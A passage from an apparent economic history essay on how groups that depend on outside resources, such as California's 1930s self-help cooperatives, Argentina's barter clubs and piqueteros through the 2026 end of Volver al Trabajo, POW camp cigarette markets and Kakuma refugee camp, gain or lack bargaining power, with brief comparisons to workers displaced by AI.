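According to a state relief report that Coffey cites, members of California's cooperatives earned goods worth an average of $12.50 a month, or 19 cents an hour. The monthly amount was between a fifth and a quarter of the minimum standard of living, so that standard must have cost $50 to $62.50 a month. Even a forty-hour week at 19 cents an hour would have brought in only about $33 a month, so longer hours alone would not have made the members self-sufficient.

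| Work | Value of an hour |
|---|---|
| Picking vegetables in return for the rejects, by one manager's estimate | About 5 cents |
| Average for cooperative members in California | 19 cents |
| Federal target for cooperatives that received production grants | 30 cents |
| California's minimum wage for women in 1932 | 33⅓ cents |
| Highest bids at a public auction of workers' labour in Los Angeles in 1932 | 50 cents |

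Most members also stayed on relief (public aid to the poor). Leab concludes that the cooperatives largely failed to provide a living but did a lot for members' morale. One woman in Compton said that her troubles seemed to leave her once she joined the sewing room and found that everyone else had troubles too.

A cooperative exchange in Dayton, Ohio, helped an employer cut workers' pay, whereas the better fallback in the earlier bargaining example raised it. A paint manufacturer sold paint to the exchange in return for its certificates, then used them to pay a quarter of its workers' wages. At the exchange's shop, 25 pounds of sugar cost $1.25 in certificates, while a local chain store charged $1.09 in cash. The workers asked for cash, but the manufacturer told them to accept the certificates or take a wage cut. If other goods had the same mark-up, being paid partly in certificates already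 amounted to a wage cut of about 3%.

Home gardens could have a similar effect. Before the Depression, the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce had advertised the city to manufacturers partly by pointing out that workers grew much of their own food. If a family needs $50 a month and its garden provides $10 worth of food, it still can't refuse a job, but it can survive on a wage of $40. When many people are competing for few jobs, employers may be able to pay only $40. A fallback that covers only part of a family's needs can therefore subsidise the family's employer.

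### Why the cooperatives declined

The supply of free food began to run out within months. By the autumn of 1932 the main harvests were over, and a growing number of cooperatives were competing for what remained. Members complained of "carrot diets" and empty commissaries. One woman said that the food made her sick after a couple of weeks, but that she had to keep eating it or starve.

The cooperatives could not make petrol, sugar for canning, electricity or spare parts, and they had little cash to buy them. One organisation had hundreds of pairs of donated shoes but could not afford to repair them. Some groups raised money with dances and baseball games. Many began asking businesses for donations, which members called "chiselling". Farmers increasingly wanted work in return for their vegetables, so some groups stopped dealing with them and went to businesses and officials instead.

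From 1933 the federal government gave the cooperatives grants, which Leab puts at $3,157,613. That would have been about $6 for each of half a million households, although most of it went to groups that produced goods. The Oakland exchange received $5,000, mainly for transport, and $7,600 for a small sawmill. The Compton group got $13,000 for trucks, gardening tools and equipment for canning, shoe repair and hairdressing. Jones and Schneider (1984), in *Self Help Production Cooperatives*, describe the subsidised groups as "government administered", and the government generally barred them from selling on the open market, where they would have competed with private firms. Their remaining buyers were other cooperatives, which had little cash, and relief agencies, which often bought in bulk at very low prices. In late 1934 Los Angeles County began paying relief in cash and no longer needed the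 cooperatives' goods.

The grants helped some groups produce more and reduced other public spending. California's relief administration estimated that self-help reduced its costs by $303,700 a year. But the grants did not make the cooperatives self-sufficient. A federal report in 1937 found that the cooperatives still needed a minimum cash income for wages, fuel and utilities, and that they had declined because they had too few paying customers.

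Federal work relief then offered members better pay. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which hired unemployed people for public projects. Its monthly pay ranged from $19 to $94, depending on skill and region. Even the lowest rate was 50% more than the average cooperative member earned, and it was paid in cash, though the hours were longer. Many men left for the WPA or for private jobs. By 1936 some groups had six women for every man, and those who stayed were often elderly or disabled. The state began closing the remaining cooperatives at the end of 1937.

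### The League and Seattle's relief system

Seattle's League gained a place in the relief system by running the commissaries. As public supplies replaced the crops and wood that members had gathered, distributing relief became its main work. In March 1932 it also backed John Dore, who won the election for mayor but soon turned against the League.

That September, the county put its own paid managers in charge of the commissaries. Police accompanied officials to at least two of them. In the Georgetown district, members refused to help the new manager, and the commissary could open for only one hour a day. They later also refused to cut wood. These refusals caused the county some trouble, but they also deprived members of food and fuel. The county had leverage too, because it controlled trucks the League needed. When it withdrew them from one branch, large amounts of cut wood stayed in the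 forest while families went without it.

Individual protests sometimes worked. One man who refused to work for his groceries lost his right to them, but got it back after protesting vigorously. According to the University of Washington, the League also forced city officials to leave alone a large shanty town called Hooverville. In February 1933 thousands of unemployed people occupied the county-city building to demand more relief. By then Communists had gained control of the League, and it soon collapsed amid internal divisions and attacks from outside.

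### Petrol and votes in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles cooperatives won more from local politicians. In July 1932 several of them formed a federation, partly to deal with officials. Its first important success was getting free petrol from the county. The chairman of the county's board of supervisors was preparing to run against the incumbent mayor, so the city responded with free groceries. Taylor and Kerr concluded that the cooperatives won these concessions through organised political pressure and did no work in return.

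In 1934, when the petrol and food grants had almost stopped, cooperative members packed the county supervisors' chamber. Their spokesman warned that without more help "this county may need a new board of supervisors". The supervisors voted to provide petrol for six more months, in steadily smaller amounts.

Conservatives also had a reason to help. In *California's Unemployed Feed Themselves*, the historian Laura Renata Martin argues that they saw the cooperatives as a way for poor people to provide for themselves without state support, although they worried that collective work might encourage socialism. The *Los Angeles Times* praised the members' "pioneer spirit". One manager boasted that local organisations supported his group because it had kept the town free of labour trouble and driven out the Communists' meetings. By then, his group had stopped working in the fields and lived on what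 he could persuade businesses to give.

### Upton Sinclair's plan to end poverty

The novelist Upton Sinclair proposed to expand the cooperatives into a much larger economy. In 1933 he launched a campaign for governor called End Poverty in California (EPIC). Under his plan, the state would acquire idle farms and factories through compulsory purchase or heavy taxes, and unemployed people would use them to make goods for themselves. The cooperatives would barter with one another, and Sinclair hoped they would eventually replace production for profit. He also proposed a progressive income tax and pensions of $50 a month for needy elderly people.

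Sinclair won the Democratic primary in August 1934 with about 436,000 votes, more than his eight Democratic opponents combined. Most of the cooperative members Kerr surveyed supported him, but some kept quiet in case the Republican governor, Frank Merriam, won. They had reason to be careful, since they depended on officials for petrol and food.

Business leaders and Republicans ran a fierce campaign against Sinclair. The film studio MGM produced fake newsreels in which actors dressed as tramps praised his plan because it had "worked well in Russia". Roosevelt did not endorse him. In November Sinclair received 879,537 votes to Merriam's 1,138,620, according to the historian James Gregory. The Social Security Administration's *Upton Sinclair* argues that he would probably have won without two late mistakes over pensions, but that is hard to show because he lost by 11 percentage points.

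His supporters still won seats in the state legislature and on the Los Angeles County board. In 1935 the state senate rejected a bill to create cooperatives across California. Both houses passed another, which would have let the largest counties organise production by the unemployed. Shortly before Merriam was due to sign it, representatives of the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce met him, and he let the bill die by not signing it. A state official then proposed a three-year experiment with 100 producer and 130 consumer cooperatives, costing $4.5 million, but business groups opposed it and it was never funded.

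In 1938 Californians elected a governor, Culbert Olson, who wanted to replace ordinary relief with cooperatives. By then legislators had found that arguing the idea would hurt business did not persuade people. The Chamber sent legislators and other leaders 10,000 copies of a 32-page argument against Olson's plan, and the legislature defeated the plan.

Sinclair's campaign may have harmed the existing cooperatives. Pasha argues in *The Self-Help Cooperative Movement in Los Angeles, 1931-1940* that the election linked them with communism and drove away their liberal and conservative allies. But the election can't fully explain their decline, because Taylor and Kerr had already found morale falling and members turning to donations before Sinclair won the primary. The WPA would also have drawn workers away regardless of the election.

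### Concessions for work and concessions for votes

Federal officials were more willing than local politicians to reward production. The Oakland exchange, whose only political demand was that officials not obstruct it, won two grants. The Los Angeles federation asked for $1 million for tools and materials, but federal administrators refused, probably because it had shown that it could distribute food but not produce much. The federation had already received $120,000 in federal and county grants for petrol and staple foods. It won these because it could unite the cooperatives and hand out supplies, but a group that accepted this aid usually lost the chance of a separate grant for equipment.

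Taxpayers also had a reason to support the cooperatives, which reduced spending on relief. In *I, Candidate for Governor*, Sinclair claimed that the state spent 270 times as much per person on the dole as the cooperatives cost per member. The comparison is misleading, because many members also received relief and the cooperatives relied on donations. But even the state's estimate that the cooperatives saved it $303,700 a year shows that their work had some value to the government.

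That value gave them little bargaining power, because members could not withhold their work without going hungry themselves. Elections and protests put more direct pressure on local officials. Piven and Cloward's theory of disruptive power would suggest this about the protests. Taylor and Kerr wanted the cooperatives to become serious producers and disapproved of "chiselling", which may have biased their account. Still, they describe chiselling as the more effective way to get supplies from local government, and the timing of the gifts before the mayoral election supports this.

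Votes may also have influenced national policy. According to KCET's *The Socialist Who Won a Democratic Primary and the Dirty Hollywood Politics*, political historians credit Sinclair's campaign with encouraging programmes such as the WPA. The campaign may have added to the pressure on Roosevelt, but an earlier federal programme had employed about four million people in the winter of 1933–34, before Sinclair won the primary.

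The cooperatives could also make new enemies by producing more. Businesses were happy for unemployed people to pick unsold carrots, which reduced the cost of relief. But by the time the cooperatives planned to run bakeries and factories and produce enough to support their members, powerful groups wanted to stop them. Businesses objected because members who made their own bread would stop buying it.

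### Idle factories and workers expected back

The factories that Sinclair wanted to use were idle because too few customers had money, not because they had become obsolete. Los Angeles dairies poured at least 12,000 gallons of milk a day into the sewers in January 1933. Taylor and Kerr found that many owners of idle plants and raw materials were willing to let cooperatives use them, since the owners were earning nothing from them. In an economy where AI kept factories and farms busy, owners would have to give up income to lend them.

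The growers would also have less reason to bargain. In the carrot example, the grower gained $14 from the deal because the crop would otherwise have rotted. If a robot could harvest the field for $2, the grower would make $12 without the pickers and only $2 more by dealing with them.

Employers in the 1930s also expected to need many of the unemployed again. Los Angeles County's rehabilitation department thought the main value of cooperatives was to help people keep their "work habits" until they found regular jobs. Many members doubted they would. The average age of members in Los Angeles was 52, and about half of roughly a hundred managers interviewed in southern California never expected to have a paid job again. But demand for labour did return across the workforce, and by 1944, with the country at war, only about 1% of American workers were unemployed. If AI could do displaced people's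 work more cheaply, neither a recovery nor a war would necessarily bring their jobs back.

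## Barter clubs and road blockades in Argentina

The American cooperatives of the 1930s combined self-help with pressure on local officials. In Argentina's crisis around 2001, separate organisations pursued the two strategies. Millions of people joined barter clubs, where they traded home-made goods for notes that the clubs printed, much like the scrip of the 1930s. Other unemployed people, known as *piqueteros* (picketers), blocked roads until the government gave them benefits.

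Argentina's economy had been shrinking since 1998. The government had fixed the peso at one US dollar, so it could not freely print more pesos, and cash became scarce. In December 2001 the government restricted bank withdrawals, riots broke out, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned. His successors gave up the fixed exchange rate a few weeks later, and the peso soon lost about two-thirds of its value. By mid-2002 more than a fifth of the workforce had no job and over half the population was poor.

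### Trading without pesos

The clubs, called *trueque* (barter), began in 1995 in Bernal, a town near Buenos Aires. *Making Markets* (Gómez, 2008) describes the founders as environmentalists whose finances were getting worse and who wanted to exchange things they made at home. At first the clubs used mutual credit, keeping a list of who owed what. If Ana buys a cake from Luis for 10 credits, her balance falls from 0 to −10 and his rises from 0 to 10. She can clear her debt by cutting another member's hair for 10 credits. The balances always add to zero, so nobody can create credits without taking on a debt.

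Mutual credit worked well in a small group but not in a large one, so the founders began printing notes. *In a complementary currency ecosystem*, from the Open University of Catalonia, reports that new members received some of these notes as, in effect, an interest-free loan and could not convert them into pesos. Members brought bread, jam and second-hand clothes to markets in church halls and empty factories. They also sold one another haircuts, sewing and repairs.

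By 2001 about a million people were trading at some 800 barter centres. *Argentina's Parallel Currency* (Gómez, 2009) puts the peak in 2002 at 4,700 marketplaces and 2.5 million participants, or about one in fifteen Argentinians. *El trueque solidario* (Fernández Mayo, 2009) puts the peak at more than seven million people. The higher figure may include whole families and the lower one only the people who traded, since 2.5 million participants with two dependants each would make 7.5 million people.

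Credits were much less useful outside the clubs, because landlords, bus companies and electricity suppliers generally wanted pesos, as did shops selling flour, cooking oil and medicine. Suppose a woman spends 4 pesos on flour and gas to bake a batch of bread, which she sells at the club for 10 credits. She can spend the credits on a haircut and a child's jumper, but not on more flour. To bake another batch, she needs 4 pesos from somewhere else, such as her husband's odd jobs. The clubs therefore depended on pesos from outside, even though their members traded in credits.

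Members still gained from using the credits. In *Secondary currency*, Colacelli and Blackburn (2009) surveyed Argentinians in 2002 and 2003 to find out who accepted credits and how this affected their economic activity. The answers fitted monetary theory's predictions about when people will accept a second currency, and people who used credits had higher incomes as a result. Credits help because an unemployed hairdresser and an unemployed baker can both gain from a trade without pesos if they can keep track of what they owe. But the people who joined were probably those with the most to gain, so someone with nothing to sell would not necessarily get the same benefit.

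Members in the city of Rosario also differed widely in their ability to profit from moving between credits and pesos, according to Saiag's *Money, Debt and Violence*. For example, a member with 3 pesos, unlike one with none, could buy a bottle of oil at a supermarket, sell it at a club for 12 credits and spend those on clothes that would have cost 6 pesos in a shop.

Such differences were possible because club prices did not simply copy shop prices. *Price Setting Mechanisms in Complementary Currencies in Argentina's Redes de Trueque* (Gomez, 2015) uses 2004 data from Buenos Aires to examine which prices followed the regular economy and which depended on considerations inside the clubs.

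### How the credits lost their value

The clubs collapsed within months of their peak. A hypothetical club shows how the causes added up. It starts with 1,000 members, who each receive 50 credits and bring ten items to market. If members spend every credit once on market day, the average price is the total credits divided by the total items.

| What happens | Credits in use | Items for sale | Average price |
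|---|---|---|---|
| The club opens with 1,000 members | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Another 1,000 people join but bring half as much each | 100,000 | 15,000 | 6.7 |
| Forgers add 50,000 credits | 150,000 | 15,000 | 10 |
| Flour and oil become too expensive, and half the goods disappear | 150,000 | 7,500 | 20 |
| Members lose trust, spend each note twice as fast and bring a third less | 150,000 | 5,000 | 60 |

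In the real clubs, the first problem was that newcomers arrived faster than goods. After the banks restricted withdrawals, people came with credits to spend but often little to sell except old clothes. The founders' network charged new clubs a small fee in pesos for notes, so it took in more money when it issued more of them. Members who spent their starting credits and then left had also taken goods without supplying any in return. Under mutual credit, their debts would have stayed on the list, but printed notes did not record who owed what.

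Forgers then copied the notes that circulated most widely. The organisers had written codes of conduct and set up bodies to enforce them, but volunteers at market stalls could not reliably spot forgeries, and the clubs had no police. Rival networks also quarrelled over who should issue credits and whose notes to accept, a rivalry whose effect UOC describes as crippling.

The shortage of basic goods in the clubs was largely caused by events outside them. Argentina exports wheat and vegetable oil, so when the peso lost value, the peso prices of both rose sharply. A member who could get flour could earn scarce pesos by selling bread in the street, and had less reason to accept credits for it. People who came to the clubs for food found mostly clothes and trinkets.

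Once prices were rising quickly, credits were likely to lose value before the next market, so members with useful goods kept them at home. North Korean traders did the same after the 2009 currency reform. That left even less to buy with credits, which reduced their value further.

Government benefits also drew people away from the clubs. In 2002 the government began paying about two million people a monthly benefit in return for work. A family with cash could buy flour at a shop instead of queuing for it at a club. By the time the economy started growing again in 2003, most of the clubs had closed. The Works Progress Administration had likewise drawn members away from the American cooperatives, which had relied less on a currency of their own.

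Some clubs survived. *Sustainability of the Argentine Complementary Currency Systems* (Gómez, 2012) compared four ways of running them on whether members accepted the leaders' authority, whether anyone enforced the rules, how well the network combined resources and how much it cost to run. None did well on all four criteria. The largest surviving networks relied on a hierarchy, which conflicts with the ideal of members governing themselves. The smallest lasted without one but had little economic effect. In a group of fifty, everyone knows who brings nothing and who passes bad notes, but a network with millions of members needs someone with the authority to limit the number of notes and exclude cheats, and members must trust that person not to print notes for friends.

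### The piqueteros

The roadblocks began in 1996 in Cutral-Có and Plaza Huincul, two oil towns in Patagonia. The government had privatised the state oil company, YPF, which then cut most of its workforce. The laid-off workers had been among the best-paid in Argentina, and many had been active in unions. They could not strike because they no longer had an employer, so they blocked the roads that carried fuel and goods. After several days the provincial governor came to negotiate and signed an agreement with them.

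That year the national government created Plan Trabajar, a work-relief programme that paid up to 200 pesos a month, then worth $200, for community work such as filling potholes and clearing weeds. It reached only about 100,000 people at a time, and each project lasted a few months. Unemployed people soon learned that blocking a road could bring some of these jobs to their area. Fifty families blocked Route 88 near Mar del Plata and won 2,700 jobs after a week. At the maximum rate, these jobs would have cost the government $540,000 a month.

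A successful roadblock also gave its organisers benefits to hand out, because fifty families could not fill 2,700 places. The government increasingly let unemployed workers' organisations choose recipients and run the projects. Many organisations gave priority to members who attended meetings and protests, which worked much like the fines in El Alto. The places were temporary, so organisations had to keep protesting to renew them, and each renewal gave members another reason to turn up.

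In *Perpetuating Social Movements amid Declining Opportunity*, Epstein (2009) describes the piqueteros as poor, unemployed people who blocked strategic roads and bridges to force concessions. By 2001 they had spread from remote oil towns to the crowded suburbs of Buenos Aires. A roadblock there could disrupt deliveries to a city of more than ten million people, and protesters could walk to it from home.

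Statistical analysis of where Plan Trabajar jobs went between 1996 and 2001 suggests that protests by unemployed workers' organisations brought an area more of them, though not throughout the period. The timing of this effect roughly fits the growth of the movement. A simple comparison of areas would be less convincing, because those with many protests also tended to have many unemployed people, who would have qualified for aid anyway. Aid can also increase protest, since an organisation with jobs to distribute attracts members who can join its next roadblock.

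In 2002 President Eduardo Duhalde introduced the much larger benefit that helped to empty the barter clubs. It paid unemployed heads of household 150 pesos a month, roughly half of what a family of four needed for food. The piqueteros' organisations controlled about a tenth of the places, and mayors controlled most of the rest. The roadblocks were one reason for the programme, but riots had just brought down a president, and the government was also under pressure from people who had never taken part in a roadblock.

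The government also used force. On 26 June 2002, police shot dead two young piqueteros, Maximiliano Kosteki and Darío Santillán, after a protest at a bridge into Buenos Aires. Photographs showed that the police had killed them, which caused widespread anger. A week later Duhalde called an early presidential election. As in El Alto the following year, killing protesters reduced the government's support among people who had not taken part.

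### Whether the benefits bought loyalty

Many researchers see Argentina's work-relief programmes as clientelism, in which politicians give people benefits in exchange for political support. Giraudy, in *The Distributive Politics of Emergency Employment Programs in Argentina (1993-2002)*, notes that earlier studies attributed the programmes' uneven spread to politicians ignoring the formal rules and using the jobs to attract voters. Recipients had good reason to attend the mayor's rallies if the mayor could give their places to other people the next month. The mayor would then have gained bargaining power over the recipients, even though protesters had forced the government to create the programme.

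*Neoliberal Workfare and the Battle for Grassroots Control in Argentina* argues that this research has largely ignored organisations that run the programmes without joining politicians' networks. It studies one of them, the Front of Organisations in Struggle, which took public money and managed it according to its own priorities. A movement can therefore accept aid and remain independent, though one case does not establish how common this was. Mayors controlled most of the places in 2002, so many recipients dealt with a politician rather than a movement of this kind.

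Organisations could also gain power over their own members. If a mother loses her benefit when she misses a protest, observers can learn little about her opinions from her attendance. But without such a rule, she could stay at home and still receive what the others had won, and if too many members did that, the roadblock would win nothing. The rule made the movement effective, but it also helped opponents accuse its leaders of extortion.

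Néstor Kirchner, who became president in 2003, gave some piquetero leaders government posts and mostly avoided sending police against the others. Unemployment fell quickly and roadblocks became less prominent, but the piquetero organisations survived. *Institutional Strengthening in a Receding Movement* (Perez 2018) traces how they developed between 2003 and 2015, and *Piqueteros after the Hype* (Kaese and Wolff 2016) found that they stayed active after 2008 even though the public and researchers paid them less attention.

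### From the unemployed to the popular economy

Many of these organisations' members collected cardboard for recycling, sewed clothes at home, sold goods in the street or cooked in neighbourhood soup kitchens, so they were not unemployed in the usual sense. From 2011 their organisations called this work the "popular economy", as Veas (2026) recounts in *Économie populaire, syndicalisme et travail socio-communautaire en Argentine*. The term refers to work that people organise themselves, often in groups and without an employer. It overlaps with the informal economy, which employs more than 40% of Argentina's workers, but leaves out people who work off the books for a boss.

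Waste pickers have no employer to bargain with, as a union normally would, so these organisations made their demands to the state. In 2016 they marched repeatedly alongside the main trade unions. That December Congress passed a social emergency law, which provided 30 billion pesos, or about $1.9 billion, over three years. At the time of the protests, the coalition of the conservative president, Mauricio Macri, had no majority in Congress, so he needed opposition votes to pass laws. He also wanted to avoid unrest in December, the month when De la Rúa had fallen.

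The law created an income supplement called the complementary social wage. Unlike relief for the unemployed, it was meant for people who worked but earned too little to live on. In 2017 it was worth about 4,000 pesos a month, half the minimum wage, so a waste picker who earned 5,000 pesos selling cardboard could have about 9,000 in total.

The law also provided for a national register of workers in the popular economy, which the government opened in 2020. In 2019 several organisations merged into the Union of Workers of the Popular Economy (UTEP), which demands labour rights for its members. Veas adds that women who ran soup kitchens and looked after children or elderly people gradually won recognition of this as work. They would struggle to win this by going on strike, because their neighbours would go hungry.

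### The benefits under Milei

Javier Milei won the presidency in November 2023 with 56% of the vote, after campaigning on cuts to public spending. By then the supplement had become part of Potenciar Trabajo, which had reached more than 1.3 million people at its peak, according to *Consecuencias de la eliminación del programa Volver al Trabajo*, a report by the opposition party Libres del Sur. A 2024 decree split the programme in two, and the part for people aged 18 to 49 became Volver al Trabajo ("Back to Work") (El Cronista, *El Gobierno dará de baja estos dos planes sociales*).

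| Programme | Recipients | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Plan Trabajar, from 1996 | About 100,000 | Up to 200 pesos |
| Unemployed heads of household, from 2002 | About 2 million | 150 pesos |
| Potenciar Trabajo, from 2020 | More than 1.3 million at its peak | Half the minimum wage |
| Volver al Trabajo, from 2024 | 917,678 in July 2026 | 78,000 pesos |

The government first let inflation erode the benefit's value. The 78,000 pesos were half the minimum wage in December 2023 but never rose again, as El Cronista's *El fin de Volver al Trabajo* (2026) points out. Prices more than doubled in 2024 alone. By July 2026 a typical family in Rosario needed about 2 million pesos a month to stay out of poverty, according to a headline in El Destape, an Argentine news site. The benefit would have covered 4% of that. By freezing it, the government avoided a vote in Congress, and the organisations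 could not point to a single day when recipients suddenly lost their income.

Milei also made roadblocks less effective. In December 2023 the government ordered police to clear blocked roads and threatened to stop the benefits of people who took part. In the earlier bargaining example, the owners lost 20 from a blockade and the workers lost 5. If the police can reopen the road quickly, the owners might lose only 8. If the workers also risk losing their benefits, they might lose 10. The blockade would then hurt the workers more than the owners, so it would win them nothing.

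In March 2026 the government announced that it would make the last payment on 9 April and offer vouchers for training courses instead. El Cronista reported in *El Gobierno anunció la finalización del programa Volver al Trabajo* that no money would pass through social organisations under the new arrangement. The organisations would thus lose their role in the programme, and their members would lose the payments. El Cronista's *Formando Capital Humano* (2026) describes how people choose a course online and receive a personal, non-transferable voucher.

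The organisations went to court, and a federal judge ordered the government to keep paying while the case continued. *Del reconocimiento de la economía popular a la mano de obra barata* (Rodríguez, 2026) cites Johanna Duarte of UTEP as saying that fewer than 10% of recipients had signed up for the courses. When the government celebrated McDonald's hiring some recipients, Duarte asked which branch someone in the remote forests of Chaco was supposed to go to. Enrolment may have been low partly because the court order let recipients keep getting their money without taking a course.

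On 14 July 2026 an appeals court lifted the order (Fuego Simondet, *La Justicia le habilitó al Gobierno dejar de pagar el plan social*, 2026). Unions said they would appeal and protest (Opera Mundi, *Decisão contra programa social afeta quase um milhão de trabalhadores na Argentina*, 2026). The organisations called roadblocks and marches across the country for 22 July, including one on Rosario's ring road (El Destape, *Organizaciones sociales de Rosario se movilizan por el desempleo*, 2026). Two days after the protests, the government was going ahead with the closure. Perfil reported that the 917,678 recipients would not move automatically to the new scheme, which pays no cash (*La motosierra de Javier Milei puso fin al último plan social*, 2026).

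The closure also threatens people who never received the benefit. El Día's *La quita de un plan por vouchers podría resentir el consumo* (2026) warned that neighbourhood shops around La Plata could lose sales. Nationwide, the payments came to about 72 billion pesos a month. If recipients and their neighbours spent 40% of their income on one another, as in the earlier example, ending the payments would reduce total local income by about 119 billion pesos a month.

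### What the clubs and the roadblocks achieved

The clubs and the work-relief benefits helped similar numbers of people in 2002, but the benefits lasted longer. The clubs supplied some food and clothing for a few years, but most members lost this when the credits failed. The piqueteros obtained pesos, which people could spend on anything, and some form of work relief continued for thirty years under presidents of different parties. Neither provided a full living. Many piquetero organisations combined protest with a parallel economy, using relief workers to run bakeries, gardens and soup kitchens. These helped feed people during protests, but they depended on the money the protests had won.

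The clubs had far less political influence. The government lost little when people used credits to trade cakes for haircuts, and it would have lost little if they had stopped. Some researchers regard a community currency as a small act of resistance against the government and the global economy, an idea that Gómez and de Wit examine in *Contestations and Contradictions in the Argentine Redes de Trueque*. Fernández Mayo, however, describes barter, like the social programmes, as a form of "social containment". On that view the clubs may even have helped the government, because people who could get some food at a club had less reason to riot.

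Most club members joined to get food and made no demands on the government, so it would be unfair to say the clubs failed to win concessions. The clubs also included many people from the impoverished middle class, while the piqueteros drew more on poor suburbs and on workers with union experience. Some families both bartered and joined blockades, so their welfare can't be credited to either strategy alone. A club with the piqueteros' leaders and demands might have won more, but it would probably have needed to block roads too.

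The recovery after 2003 makes the comparison harder still. High prices for soya and other exports raised tax revenue, some of which the government could spend on benefits, while falling unemployment reduced the number of people asking for them. The organisations were therefore bargaining with a government that could afford to give way. Milei's government had promised voters that it would not give way, and it had won an election without the organisations' support.

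## A prisoner-of-war camp and a refugee camp that live on rations

Argentina's barter clubs needed pesos from outside to buy flour and oil. People in a prisoner-of-war camp or a remote refugee camp depend on outsiders for nearly everything, because they have little land, few tools and no right to leave, but they still trade busily with one another. Accounts of both kinds of camp help show how much this trade is worth to them and whether it gives them any influence over whoever sends the food.

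### Equal rations and different tastes

R. A. Radford, a British officer who had studied economics, was a prisoner in Italy and Germany during the Second World War. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes camps of 1,200 to 2,500 men who did no paid work for their captors. They lived on German or Italian rations and, above all, on Red Cross parcels of tinned milk, jam, butter, beef, chocolate, sugar and cigarettes. Everyone received about the same, apart from private parcels from home.

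The prisoners traded because they wanted different things. A non-smoker would swap his cigarettes for a friend's chocolate. Sikh prisoners at first gave up their tinned beef for almost any other food, then learned to insist on jam and margarine. Prices varied from hut to hut, and prisoners told stories of a padre who set off round the camp with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with a complete parcel and still had both. Such profits became rarer once each hut had a notice board for offers and requests, because everyone could see the usual prices.

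Within about a month, prisoners were quoting prices in cigarettes, and even non-smokers accepted them as payment. Cigarettes were similar to one another, kept fairly well and suited small purchases. A shirt cost about 80 cigarettes, a good pastel portrait cost 30, and laundrymen charged 2 per garment. One prisoner ran a coffee stall and hired others to gather fuel and tend the fire, but he expanded too far and lost several hundred cigarettes.

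Services like these were a small part of the trade. Radford's main observation is that "a market came into existence without labour or production". Suppose two prisoners each receive 4 bars of chocolate and 40 cigarettes, and the non-smoker gives the smoker all 40 cigarettes for 3 bars. The non-smoker now has 7 bars, and the smoker has 1 bar and 80 cigarettes. Both are happier, but together they still have 8 bars and 80 cigarettes. The local income formula assumes that people can make things for one another, but these prisoners could make very little. If the Red Cross sent half as much, trading could not make up the loss.

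### Money that people smoked

The Red Cross usually issued each man 25 or 50 cigarettes a week. Prisoners used cigarettes as money but also smoked them, so between deliveries the supply shrank and prices fell. Every few months, several hundred thousand cigarettes might arrive within two weeks, and prices rose sharply. If a camp has 100,000 cigarettes and a tin of jam costs 10, the price will drop to about 5 once the men have smoked half of them, as long as the amount of food for sale stays the same.

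People with savings could profit from these swings. One trader started with about 50 cigarettes, bought rations on the day they arrived and sold them just before the next issue, when people were hungriest. He smoked his profit and kept the original 50. Although rations were equal, heavy smokers did worst. Some sold so much food that they became malnourished, and for a time the camp banned trade in German rations.

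Around D-Day, in June 1944, food was plentiful and the prisoners opened a restaurant with a band. To protect the restaurant from cigarette shortages, it and the camp's non-profit shop issued paper notes called Bully Marks, after tinned "bully" beef. The shop bought food with the notes and held enough food to redeem them all. At first a Bully Mark was worth one cigarette.

In August, deliveries of parcels and cigarettes fell by half. People no longer wanted to trade scarce food for paper that they could spend only on snacks and whatever the shop had left. The shop filled up with dried fruit, chocolate and sugar that the restaurant couldn't use. The note's value fell to four-fifths of a cigarette, then lower, and eventually nobody outside the restaurant would take it.

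Unlike Argentina's barter clubs, the camp's organisers had not printed too many notes. Everyone who held Bully Marks eventually got their full value in cups of coffee or prunes, but people who had given up jam for them were annoyed to end up with prunes. The camp's attempt to fix prices failed for a similar reason. Officials could cross out any advertisement priced more than 5% away from the recommended price, but they were slow to change the recommended prices as some foods became scarcer than others. Sellers turned to the black market, and the officials gave up.

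Red Cross cigarettes ran out in January 1945 and food parcels in February. Men almost gave food away for something to smoke, laundries closed or asked for pounds sterling, and the notice boards filled with offers that nobody accepted. The prisoners were as skilled at trading as they had been the previous summer, but they had far less to trade. American troops reached the camp on 12 April.

### Bribing the guards

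Prisoners also gained some influence by trading with their guards. Cigarettes, coffee, chocolate and soap were scarce in wartime Germany. According to *Rackets and Resistance*, in the Episodes & Studies series of New Zealand's official war history, prisoners used the ones in their parcels to obtain radios, cameras and genuine identity papers for forgers to copy. Radford heard that coffee from one camp sold for "phenomenal prices" in Munich's black-market cafés.

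After a guard had taken a bribe, the prisoners could threaten to report him. Suppose he rates the benefit of a packet of coffee at 10 and the risk of smuggling in a camera at 15. He will refuse to smuggle one in for a single packet. But if he has already taken coffee for a smaller favour, and rates the harm of being exposed at 100, he may bring the camera for nothing. He still won't open the gate if he expects to be shot for it. According to the official history, too, no guard would do more than a certain amount. Guards did warn prisoners of coming searches by the Gestapo, the secret police, partly because they would be in trouble too if the searchers found contraband.

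This was real bargaining power, since a guard had a lot to lose by refusing. It came from the Red Cross, which supplied the bribes, and from the German army, which would punish the guard. The prisoners' trade with one another contributed little. The prisoners also had to control who used this power. In at least two camps the senior British officer allowed only selected officers to trade with guards, and only for intelligence, security or escape equipment. Elsewhere, men paid cigarettes to avoid being sent out on working parties, so someone poorer could end up going instead.

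Prisoners who could influence a guard could not influence the German government, which decided whether parcels got through. British prisoners had some protection from that government because Britain held German prisoners whom Germany wanted treated well, but Soviet prisoners had much less. More than half of the roughly 5.7 million Soviet soldiers whom Germany captured died, many of them from hunger. Nazi racial policy was a large part of the reason, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of bargaining power, but trading inside the camps could not have fed them.

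### The market in Kakuma

Kakuma, in the dry north-west of Kenya, opened in 1992 as a camp for people escaping war in Sudan. By August 2025, Kakuma and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement had more than 300,000 refugees, most of them from South Sudan and Somalia.

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private business, studied Kakuma as a company would study a new market. IFC's *Kakuma as a Marketplace* (2018) reports a survey of 1,400 households in the camp and the nearby town in October and November 2016. It estimates that households across the camp and town spent a total of $56.2 million a year.

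| | Camp | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 160,000 | 60,000 |
| Household spending per year | $16.5 million | $39.7 million |
| Spending per resident per year | About $100 | About $660 |
| Respondents who owned a business or worked for themselves | 12% | 39% |
| Average monthly income | $54 | $154 |

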